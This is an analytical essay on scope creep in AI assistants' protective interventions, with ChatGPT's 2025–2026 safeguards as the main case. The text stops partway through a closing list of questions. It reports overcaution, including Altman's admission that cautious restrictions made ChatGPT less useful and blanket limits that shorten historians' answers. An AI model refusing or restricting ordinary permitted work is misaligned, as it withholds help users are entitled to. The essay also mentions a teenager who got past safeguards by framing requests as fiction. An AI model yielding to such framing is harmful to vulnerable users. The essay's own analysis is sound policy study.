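# How Well-Meant Interventions by AI Assistants Widen Over Time, and What Could Keep Them Bounded

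## What an advisory intervention is and how its scope is described

AI assistants are programs that people instruct in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines advanced assistants as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Assistants mostly write answers to requests, but they sometimes add a warning, suggest a helpline or decline to continue, usually to protect somebody.

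OpenAI (2025) describes a small case of this in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. A user cooking on a live video call with the assistant steps out of view, leaving a pan on the lit stove. The assistant should say nothing at first. If dark smoke later comes from the pan, the assistant should speak up without being asked, telling the user that the pan seems to be smoking a lot and to please be careful. OpenAI marks it as a fault to raise the alarm as soon as the user walks off, or to stay silent once the smoke appears.

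An assistant's threshold is the amount of evidence of risk it needs before it intervenes. In OpenAI's kitchen example, the threshold is smoke. If the user had only gone to fetch the salt and the pan was fine, a warning would have been a needless intervention, or false positive. Silence over a burning pan would have been a missed case, or false negative. The threshold applies to what the assistant could see at the time, while false positives and false negatives depend on what was really happening. The pan later smokes, so an early warning would have turned out to be right, but OpenAI still counts it as premature because an unattended pan was not enough evidence.

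### Kinds of intervention, by strength

An advisory intervention is anything an assistant or its operator (the company that runs the product) does, unasked, to steer or protect a user or other people. When a user holds up a knife and asks whether their chopping technique is right, a remark about their loose grip answers the question, so it isn't an intervention. The term "advisory" slightly understates the stronger kinds, which do more than advise.

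Strength is how much control a measure takes from the user. A caveat is at the weak end. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, with no sign of wanting to build one. The assistant answers in full and adds a note that explosives are dangerous and that the explanation is not for practical use. A warning, like the one about the pan, is slightly stronger because it interrupts the user. So is a break reminder, which suggests that the user stop for a while. The user can ignore either.

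A redirection replaces what the user wanted with something else. In one of OpenAI's invented examples, a user who has not slept for two nights and feels close to universal truths wants the cheapest direct flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and it lists no flights. A refusal withholds what the user wanted and may offer nothing in its place. If the user with the spherical bomb says that they mean to build it, the assistant should decline to do the calculation. The ordering is rough here, because losing the flights may matter more to a user than losing arithmetic that any calculator can do.

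Ending the chat also withholds answers to whatever the user might have asked next. The October 2025 Model Spec ruled this out for conversations about mental health, in which the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation". An alert to a third party is among the strongest interventions, because it prompts other people to act and the user cannot undo it by closing the window. For example, OpenAI announced that, as part of ChatGPT's parental controls, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive a notification when the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. An alert can also go further than the developer wants. When a frightened user reports someone hanging around outside the house at night, the Model Spec's approved answer tells the user to call the emergency services, while a reply in which the assistant says it is contacting the police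 itself is labelled "Overstepping".

The weaker kinds of intervention are close to what behavioural economists call a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. A break reminder that the user can dismiss fits this definition, but a refusal does not because it removes an option.

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good. Whether a measure is paternalistic depends on whom it protects, not on how strong it is. Declining to help with the bomb is not paternalism, because it protects other people, but withholding the flights is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which replaced the earlier one on 29 October 2026. The quoted passage allows a model to point out that a user might later regret sending an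 angry email. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the user's and so risks "paternalism or worse". Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, likewise warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, however good the intention.

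### Where interventions come from

A user who sees a line of text has little way of knowing what produced it. It could have come from several sources, which differ in how easily the operator can change them.

Some interventions are habits that the model acquired in training. According to Sharma and colleagues, a developer usually trains a model on a very large body of text and then adjusts it using human feedback on its answers. Often a separate "preference model" learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in training the assistant. Developers now also generate training examples from their own written principles. If an assistant has learned in this way to mention a helpline, the habit is spread through the model's numerical weights rather than stored as a rule it looks up, and changing the habit itself takes more training. OpenAI did such training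 when it worked with mental health experts to teach ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and guide people towards professional care.

The written principles are themselves a source. Model guidance is a developer's public document on how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A company can rewrite such a document quickly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, for example, announced a reorganisation of the whole document around five values. But new wording affects the models only once training or an instruction carries it over, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guidance and behaviour can therefore differ for a time, and comparing two versions of the document shows what the developer intends, which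 is not quite the same as what users encounter.

System prompts work faster. They are instructions that the operator places before a conversation, and the user does not normally see them. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models, and from users. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, the company's system messages ranked below a set of fixed rules and above anything a developer or user wrote. OpenAI said it included this level because rules may need to vary with the product and with user characteristics such as age. Two people using the same model can therefore receive different interventions.

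Some interventions use a classifier, which is separate from the assistant. Anthropic describes a classifier as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. The one it runs on Claude.ai looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner points the user to a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or resources for their country. The operator decides separately how to respond to what a classifier detects, and may change the model instead of showing a banner. OpenAI, for example, moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. An operator can retrain a classifier, or lower the score at which it reacts, without changing the assistant.

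Human reviewers are mostly involved in stronger interventions. An operator can employ people to read conversations that software has flagged and decide whether, for example, to close an account or contact the authorities. The reviewers follow instructions that the operator can revise at any time.

Lastly, some interventions are ordinary product features. ChatGPT's break reminder, for example, is a short pop-up that could run on a timer alone. According to Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*, the message opens with "Just checking in", followed by a note that the user has been chatting for a while and a question about whether this is a good time for a break.

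Of these sources, only trained habits require a new or retrained model to change. System prompts, classifiers, reviewers' instructions and product features can change from one day to the next under the same model name. The text of model guidance can also change at once, but the model's habits follow later. The sources also overlap. Anthropic tells users that crisis resources may appear either in a banner or in Claude's own response, so cutting back the banner would not necessarily stop Claude from offering the same helpline.

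### The six dimensions of scope

The scope of an intervention is what it covers, and a full description needs six dimensions.

The subject is what triggers the intervention, such as self-harm, gambling or a pan on the stove. It can be wider than a feature's name suggests. For example, fictional scenarios also trigger Anthropic's crisis banner. The threshold is the amount of evidence of risk needed to trigger the intervention. The people covered are those whose conduct or welfare the intervention is about. They may be a narrow group, such as teenagers with linked accounts, or everyone. They may also include people who do not use the product, as when Anthropic's suicide and self-harm systems respond to a user who wants guidance on helping somebody else in distress.

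The data observed are whatever the system examines to make its decision, such as the latest message, the whole conversation, earlier conversations, a camera feed or the age on the account. Strength is the scale already described, from a caveat to an alert. The remaining dimension is who else is told, meaning anyone outside the conversation who learns that something happened. Stronger interventions usually involve telling more people, but an assistant might show the user only a mild caveat while the operator passes the conversation to a reviewer.

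Scope widens with increases in five of the dimensions and with decreases in the threshold.

An invented example shows all six. An assistant has a feature called "Break reminder", and its operator revises the feature several times over two years.

| Dimension | First version | Widened version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Long sessions | Long sessions, late-night use and low mood |
| Threshold | Three hours without a pause | Forty-five minutes, or one remark that suggests tiredness or sadness |
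| People covered | Adults who switch the feature on | All users, teenagers included, unless they switch it off |
| Data observed | A session timer | The timer, the text of the messages and the past month's chats |
| Strength | One line of text that the user can dismiss | A fifteen-minute lock on the chat |
| Who else is told | Nobody | A family member whose account is linked to the user's |

Suppose a man talks to the assistant for an hour after work, has a sister linked to his account, and has never opened the settings. Under the first version, he does not know the feature exists. Under the widened version, it makes him wait fifteen minutes every evening and notifies his sister. The first version is a nudge, but the widened one is paternalism because it forbids him something during those fifteen minutes for his own good.

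The feature is still called "Break reminder" in the settings menu, and after each revision the operator could truthfully have told users that it had improved its break reminders. Announcements of real features routinely leave room for such changes. When OpenAI introduced reminders in ChatGPT, it said that it would keep adjusting "when and how they show up". That is a reasonable thing to say about a new feature, and it covers changes to the threshold and quite possibly to the strength.

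Some of the rows depend on one another. A timer cannot detect low mood, so once the subject includes mood, the system has to read what people write. An operator that announces only the new subject ("the reminder now also looks out for low mood") therefore leaves out a change in the data observed, which users would have to work out for themselves. Similarly, the operator has to know who a family member is before it can tell them anything. Strength depends less on the other rows, since the same timer can trigger a line of text or a lock.

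The threshold and the people covered are easy to confuse, because changing either can mean that more people see the message. If the operator had kept the feature for adults who switch it on and only cut the threshold from three hours to forty-five minutes, the feature would have covered the same people, but far more of them would have seen the reminder. A count of users who saw a reminder last month doesn't show which of the two changed.

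Scope can also shrink on each of these dimensions, and an operator might have had a sound reason for every row of the table. Scope creep is growth that nobody justified as a whole, even if each step had a reason. The questions are why the scope of such interventions grows, when that growth is wrong, and what could limit it.

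## How ChatGPT's safeguards for distress and violence widened in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT's safeguards are the best-documented case of an AI assistant's interventions widening. Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI announced changes to them every few months, usually with a reason, and reporters covered the deaths, lawsuits and ministerial meetings that came before several of the changes. Most of the record is OpenAI's own descriptions of its rules, so it is better evidence of what the company told the public than of what users saw.

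### Helplines, break reminders and human review

The earliest measures concerned suicide. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and answer in supportive language. If a user expressed suicidal intent, ChatGPT referred them to a source of help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers blocked answers that broke these rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who had not logged in. In August 2025 OpenAI added the break reminder for very long sessions, and like the earlier measures, the reminder did not involve telling anyone else.

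In February 2025, OpenAI also eased its safeguards on roleplay and fiction, according to Creative Collaboration's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica report. The report connects that change to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his requests as fiction. Raine killed himself in the spring of 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in the last week of August.

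OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* that same week, on 26 August. It wrote that it had planned to wait until its next major update, but decided to publish sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists other deaths in the news. A 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, and a mother had written that her 29-year-old daughter asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note.

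Most of OpenAI's post was about users in distress, but one paragraph dealt with users who might hurt other people. When the company's systems detected a user planning to harm others, they passed the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The German technology site heise online asked whether OpenAI therefore scanned every conversation, including those of paying subscribers, but had not received an answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*.

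Under the heading "Expand interventions to more people in crisis", OpenAI also said it wanted ChatGPT to respond to kinds of distress other than acute self-harm, the focus of its first safeguards. Its example was a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and encourage it by asking curious questions, so OpenAI was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest. The company was also exploring ways to reach people before a crisis became acute, and adjusting its classifiers' thresholds because the classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content and let it through.

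### Parental alerts, age estimates and more freedom for adults

A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, including the alerts about acute distress described earlier. With these alerts, a family member could learn for the first time in this sequence that something had happened in a chat. Parents cannot read the conversations, and an alert contains only what they need to support the teenager's safety. A trained reviewer looks at each case before OpenAI sends an alert.

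The controls work only for families that set them up. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a system to reach other teenagers by estimating age from how a person uses ChatGPT. In uncertain cases, VentureBeat quoted the company as saying, it would "play it safe and default to the under-18 experience". Some users would have to upload an identity card to prove they were adults. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI might inform the authorities at signs of "imminent harm", a term the company had not clearly defined.

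Age prediction extended the teenage rules to any adult whose habits looked young. It also widened the data observed. A crisis message can be recognized from its words alone, but an age estimate draws on patterns of use, including those of people who never mention anything dangerous.

OpenAI paired this plan with looser rules for adults, who would be able to explore in creative writing some subjects that were closed to teenagers. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the principles of teenage safety, privacy and freedom "are in conflict." On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company now had better tools, so it would relax the restrictions in most cases,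 and from December it planned to allow erotica for verified adults.

In his post, Altman plainly admits that caution had led to needless interventions. The remedy depended on estimating users' ages, because OpenAI could relax the rules for adults only if it could tell which users were adults. Adults were to get fewer restrictions in exchange for more observation, while teenagers got more restrictions and more observation. In December the company added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, attributes the change to growing pressure over how AI products treat young people.

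### Tumbler Ridge and the criteria for telling the police

The next changes followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 24 February 2026, four Canadian ministers met OpenAI to discuss the shooting. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, describing what the company had known.

OpenAI's automated system had detected the perpetrator's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the perpetrator's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported it to the police.

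This account also corrects the chronology, because reviewers were already weighing police referral in June 2025, two months before the August post made the practice public.

O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its referral criteria "more flexible". A user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI no longer treated that silence as ruling out a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria it would have referred the June 2025 account. Work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, so the change was not simply a reply to the ministers. But O'Leary told them that their message had come through "loud and clear", and she added commitments:

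- to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government;
- to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which the ministers had requested;
- to improve the detection of banned users who return;
- to review periodically the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violent activity.

O'Leary also wrote that most people use ChatGPT responsibly and that OpenAI has to protect their privacy. She did not estimate how many other accounts the flexible criteria would have caught. That number is needed to judge the burden on those users, and it can't be inferred from a single case in which the old threshold was known to have failed only afterwards.

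OpenAI described the system more fully on 28 April 2026, in *Our commitment to community safety*. The post opens by mentioning mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials. Software tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can ban the user, dismiss the case or send it for deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban.

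Under the referral rule in its August 2025 post, OpenAI "may" refer a case only if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In April the company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer wording drops "may" and "serious physical" but adds "credible". OpenAI did not explain the differences, and some of them could be loose drafting.

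In the April post, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had become better at recognising danger across a long conversation or several conversations, because a single message can look harmless when the pattern does not. In a separate post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which give the model relevant context about risk. In its own tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. The method covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cyber security.

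### Trusted Contact and ChatGPT for Teens

Alerts about self-harm reached adults on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the feature as an extension of the parental alerts to anyone over 18 who wants it. The company had floated the idea in August 2025. Its stated reason is that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. The procedure runs as follows:

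1. A user names one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. Specially trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
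4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app message. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without any part of the conversation.

The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. Unlike the automatic age estimate, the feature covers only adults who opt in, and the user is told about a possible alert before it is sent. OpenAI acknowledged that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is going through. The posts of April and May mention the police only for cases where other people are in danger. Users at risk of harming themselves are directed to helplines, emergency services or someone they chose.

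ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had argued that shutting teenagers out until adulthood would leave them less prepared for a technology that will shape their future, so their access must come with protections designed for them. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes into the teenage version automatically. OpenAI also added some alerts about eating disorders for parents with linked accounts, along with break reminders and a caution against uploading private images for teenagers.

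OpenAI also added a "responsible homework reminder", which has little to do with distress or violence. It detects when a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirects them to Study Mode, which offers guiding questions instead of a quick answer. OpenAI's reason is that AI should support learning. The harm the reminder is meant to prevent is a missed chance to learn, and the evidence for it is that a student seems to want the answer.

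At this point OpenAI was under pressure to do more. CNN Newsource's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) covered the launch alongside lawsuits against the company, and quoted OpenAI's head of youth and families saying that "any one of these instances is too many". *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky for the child-safety group Common Sense Media, approved of separate experiences for minors but asked for evidence that the protections worked. In October the group published its own tests. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product failed in five key areas.

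### The measures of 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026, a day after reorganising the Model Spec, OpenAI published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), the protections are meant to prevent real-world violence and come amid growing scrutiny of how chatbots affect young users and how companies detect threats. OpenAI promised to start introducing the protections within a few weeks.

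The broadest safeguard concerns past mass attacks. ChatGPT is to give less detail about them and their perpetrators, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, describe how the attacker obtained weapons and equipment, or closely compare attacks by the harm they caused. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's rule that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

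A limit of this kind has no threshold in the usual sense, because it requires no evidence about the user. A historian and someone planning an attack get the same shortened answer. The system doesn't have to infer intent, which it may do badly, but the historian gets a less useful answer.

When an adult's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. OpenAI is working to apply the same stricter limits to anyone it predicts to be under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems. The system that estimates age now keeps checking new signals, and an adult misclassified as a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an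 outside verification company.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Repeated signs of fixation can be enough for a pause, whereas OpenAI bans users after finding that they broke its rules on violent activity. OpenAI says it aims to intervene earlier and is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention. Under the Model Spec a year earlier, the assistant was never to quit a conversation about mental health. Some conversations will involve both mental health and violence, such as when a user in despair keeps returning to the idea of hurting a relative.

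Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on a similar alert for pauses. It has not published a definition of warning signs, and wrote in the same post that it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably and determine when and how to intervene".

OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and wrote that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, followed up the two news stories OpenAI had linked as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They alleged that he had talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police.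 OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

That case supports the claim that referrals can lead to arrest, but it cannot be one of the 200. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began.

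OpenAI also promised in the post to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. On 16 November, before the first report was due, it announced more interventions in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. These interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

### The steps on the six dimensions

The table codes each main step by what OpenAI announced or disclosed. A dash means that it announced no clear change on that dimension.

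| Step | Subject | Threshold | People covered | Data observed | Strength | Who else is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helplines and break reminders, to August 2025 | Suicidal intent; long sessions | Stated intent; a very long session | All users | The conversation; its length | Reminder, redirection, refusal | Nobody |
| Review and referral, disclosed August 2025 | Harm to others | For referral, an imminent threat of serious physical harm | All users | Flagged conversations, read by staff | Ban, police referral | Reviewers, police |
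| Parental controls, September 2025 | Acute distress | Possible signs, confirmed by a reviewer | Teenagers with linked accounts | – | Alert | Parents |
| Age prediction, announced September 2025 | – | Doubt about age | Anyone who may be under 18 | Patterns of use, some identity cards | Teenage rules | – |
| Altman's post on adults, October 2025 | Narrower | – | Adults | – | Weaker | – |
| Letter to Canada, February 2026 | – | Lower: no stated target, means or timing needed | – | More checks for returning users | – | Direct contacts with Canadian police |
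| Safety post, April 2026 | – | "Imminent and credible risk" | – | Patterns across conversations | – | – |
| Trusted Contact, May 2026 | Self-harm | Serious concern, confirmed by a reviewer | Adults who opt in | – | Alert | One chosen adult |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Eating disorders, homework, private images | For homework, an apparent shortcut | Declared or estimated teenagers | – | Reminder, redirection, alert | Parents, on eating disorders |
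| Measures of 30 October 2026 | Past attacks, weapons, fixation on violence | None for past attacks, or for teenagers and weapons; signs of fixation for ended chats | All users, with stricter rules for teenagers | Recent chats, new age signals | Shorter answers, ended chats, paused accounts | Parents, on pauses (planned) |

The scope of the safeguards widened on every dimension at some point, though no single step widened all of them. Altman's post is the only row in the table that mainly narrows the scope. The earlier easing of the rules on fiction also narrowed it, but predates the period the table covers.

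A row records a rule but not how often it was applied. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gave no figures for chats ended, accounts paused or banned, or adults wrongly classed as teenagers. It published a referral total for only one quarter. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the average user met more interventions in late 2026 than in early 2025, or how many of them were needless. The rules could have multiplied while better classifiers made mistakes rarer. Common Sense Media's tests also show that a stated protection can fail in use.

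The order of events is also weak evidence about causes. The August 2025 post came out in the week of the Raine lawsuit, but OpenAI had already been planning to write about the subject. O'Leary's letter is the clearest evidence of outside pressure, since she attributes one commitment to a request from the ministers. For most of the other steps, the public evidence consists of the company's stated reason and other news from the same time.

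### Anthropic's ended chats and police referrals

Anthropic gave some versions of Claude the ability to end a chat in August 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced a similar feature. Roth reports in *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'* that Anthropic added it to Opus 4 and 4.1 because of the "apparent distress" that harmful or abusive conversations caused Claude. Both features affect the user in the same way, but Anthropic introduced its version to protect the model, while OpenAI's is meant to prevent violence between people.

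Anthropic also reports users to the police. In October 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after the company reported a chat in which she had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*. Human reviewers had flagged the conversation, in which she later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), which cites a report by Tom's Hardware. According to the same report, at least three such conversations had reached the police since August, though it is unclear whether all came from Anthropic.

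Common Dreams, drawing on The San Francisco Standard, reports that Anthropic also told the police about a user who claimed to have bought a rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic did not give the police transcripts, so they could not use the user's own words to judge how serious the threat was. Common Dreams dates the call to "last year", whereas *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the San Francisco and Florida referrals within six weeks of each other. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral. OpenAI has published a loose formula for its referrals, so outsiders can notice if the wording changes.

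## What separates creep from justified growth

Growth in scope is scope creep unless someone has justified it as a whole, by comparing the present scope with the one first announced and explaining why the entire difference is worth its drawbacks. The operator of the invented break reminder might defend the shorter timer, then the reading of messages, then the notice to the man's sister, comparing each change only with the version just before it. If nobody defends the whole change from a line of text the man can dismiss to a locked chat and a notified relative, the growth is scope creep, even if the final version does some good.

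Mission creep is an expansion of an organisation's goals. A company that set out to stop its assistant from making a suicidal crisis worse might come to feel responsible for its users' sleep, studies and friendships. Function creep is the use of a tool or dataset for a purpose other than the one that justified building it. If the operator used the reminder's records of late-night chats to sell advertising, that would be function creep but not scope creep, because no intervention would have grown. An intervention whose threshold keeps falling while its purpose stays the same can be scope creep without function creep.

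Learning means correcting a rule so that it serves its original purpose better. Like creep, it can widen the rule's scope, as when OpenAI adjusted the classifiers that had let serious content through. The two can look the same from the outside because in both cases more people encounter the intervention.

### What Koops adds to "new use"

Hundreds of publications a year complain of function creep, but in *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found no earlier paper on the concept itself. He defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

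Koops's definition is narrower than "new use". A library, for example, keeps loan records to get its books back. If it also uses them to decide which titles to buy more copies of, few readers would mind this new use. If it starts telling the police who borrowed books on explosives, the staff run much the same search on the same records, but borrowing a book has become a different kind of act. This change is transformative in Koops's sense. It is imperceptible if the library presents it as one more report from the loans system, and contestable because readers could reasonably have objected if they had known about it.

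Innovation can transform a system as much as function creep does. For Koops, the difference is that in function creep people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as a transformation that needs discussion. Holding that discussion therefore answers part of the objection, and people may still decide to keep the new use. *Function creep*, an explainer on digital ethics, points out that people can get used to changes they would at first have rejected, so delay makes the discussion harder.

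### From child abuse images to terrorist material

Hash-matching is a hard case for any account of creep, because companies extended it in public and for serious reasons. A hash is a short code computed from an image. A company with a list of hashes can recognise a copy of a known image when someone uploads it, without anyone looking at it. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) traces how the method spread. The researcher Hany Farid and Microsoft developed a version called PhotoDNA in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. Non-profits such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States keep the lists. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016.

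The method suits these images because people agree on what they are and no context makes them acceptable. Lists can still contain mistakes. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps a British list, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all.

When a similar database for terrorist material was proposed in 2016, social media companies hesitated. Executives said that the definition of terrorist speech was much more disputed, and some governments use the word "terrorist" to silence opponents. One predicted that once governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking". By the end of the year the companies had announced one anyway. Douek attributes the reversal to the public turning against technology companies and to European Union legislators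 threatening to legislate after attacks in Paris and Brussels.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry-led body, came to run the database. After a gunman livestreamed a massacre in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, its members added more than 800 hashes. A Facebook executive told US senators that companies had worked to "expand the mandate" of the Forum and were sharing a wider variety of violent incidents. Others wanted similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech, and often cited the earlier databases as the model.

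Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels", in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. As of early 2020, nobody outside the Forum could see what was in its database or who had added an item, and no independent body could audit it. One platform's mistake could spread to all the others. Douek also argues that cooperation makes decisions look more legitimate than they are, since "hashing" sounds technical although people choose what to hash. Small platforms without the staff to check each match in effect adopt the large ones' standards. When the same video then disappears everywhere, many companies seem to have reached the same view independently. The Forum's first transparency report, about 1,500 words long, used the number of hashes added as its main measure, which rewards adding hashes whether or not they are accurate.

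The same essay contains a good defence of the extension. Terrorist groups banned from one platform move to another, often a smaller one that cannot afford its own detection tools. Mariusz Żurawek, a 26-year-old Pole, was running JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures, by himself when Islamic State propagandists began using it. He struggled to moderate Arabic content and could have removed all of it. Joining the Forum gave him a less drastic option, so in this case the shared database probably protected a good deal of harmless speech. The Forum was also credited with stopping footage of a 2019 shooting in Halle, Germany, from going viral, although outsiders could not check how much of it the members had caught.

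Koops's definition fits this history only in part, because the companies announced the database and newspapers had covered their doubts. The change in kind was easier to miss, since checking uploads against a second list looks like more of the same. But journalists, academics and campaigners against extremism sometimes have good reasons to share terrorist footage, and hash matching cannot separate their copies from a recruiter's. Farid himself has written that the technology is "agnostic as to what it searches for and removes". Its success with child abuse images is therefore no evidence that a new category belongs on the list. Douek accepts that there may be a case for sharing hashes of footage as extreme as Christchurch, with oversight and a barrier against further spread. She does not accept leaving a category as vague as "glorification of terrorism" to an industry consensus.

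### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos with hashes of known child abuse images. The plan raised fears that the scanning would be extended, even before any had taken place. According to Apple's FAQ, *Expanded Protections for Children*, the system would check only photos that users chose to upload to iCloud Photos, and the company would learn only about accounts that stored collections of known images. Staff would check matches before reporting anyone. WeProtect Global Alliance, a child-protection coalition, welcomed the plan in *Apple's fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer*.

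The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that even a "narrowly scoped backdoor is still a backdoor", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Apple defends tech for detecting child abuse images amid privacy concerns*. 9to5Mac (2021) illustrated the worry with the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square, which China censors. A repressive government could supply a list that included the photograph, and phones would find it just as they would find abuse images. Apple answered that it would "refuse any such demands", but the critics' point was that only this promise would prevent wider use.

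Apple postponed the scanning in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. When a child-safety group, the Heat Initiative, asked about the decision in 2023, Apple replied that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had said two years earlier. Critics had also raised other objections, including security risks, so the fear that Apple would extend the scanning was only part of the reason. If Apple would have kept its promise not to extend it, the critics prevented no abuse of the system, and some cases of child abuse went unreported.

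### Five questions about a wider scope

Examining each extension when it comes keeps a lot of useful protection that would be lost by rejecting every first step because of what might follow. Five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Does the new scope serve the original purpose, in the words the operator used when it introduced the measure?
2. Did the operator give evidence for the part that is new, such as real cases that the old rule missed?
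3. Did the operator count the needless interventions, or at least estimate them?
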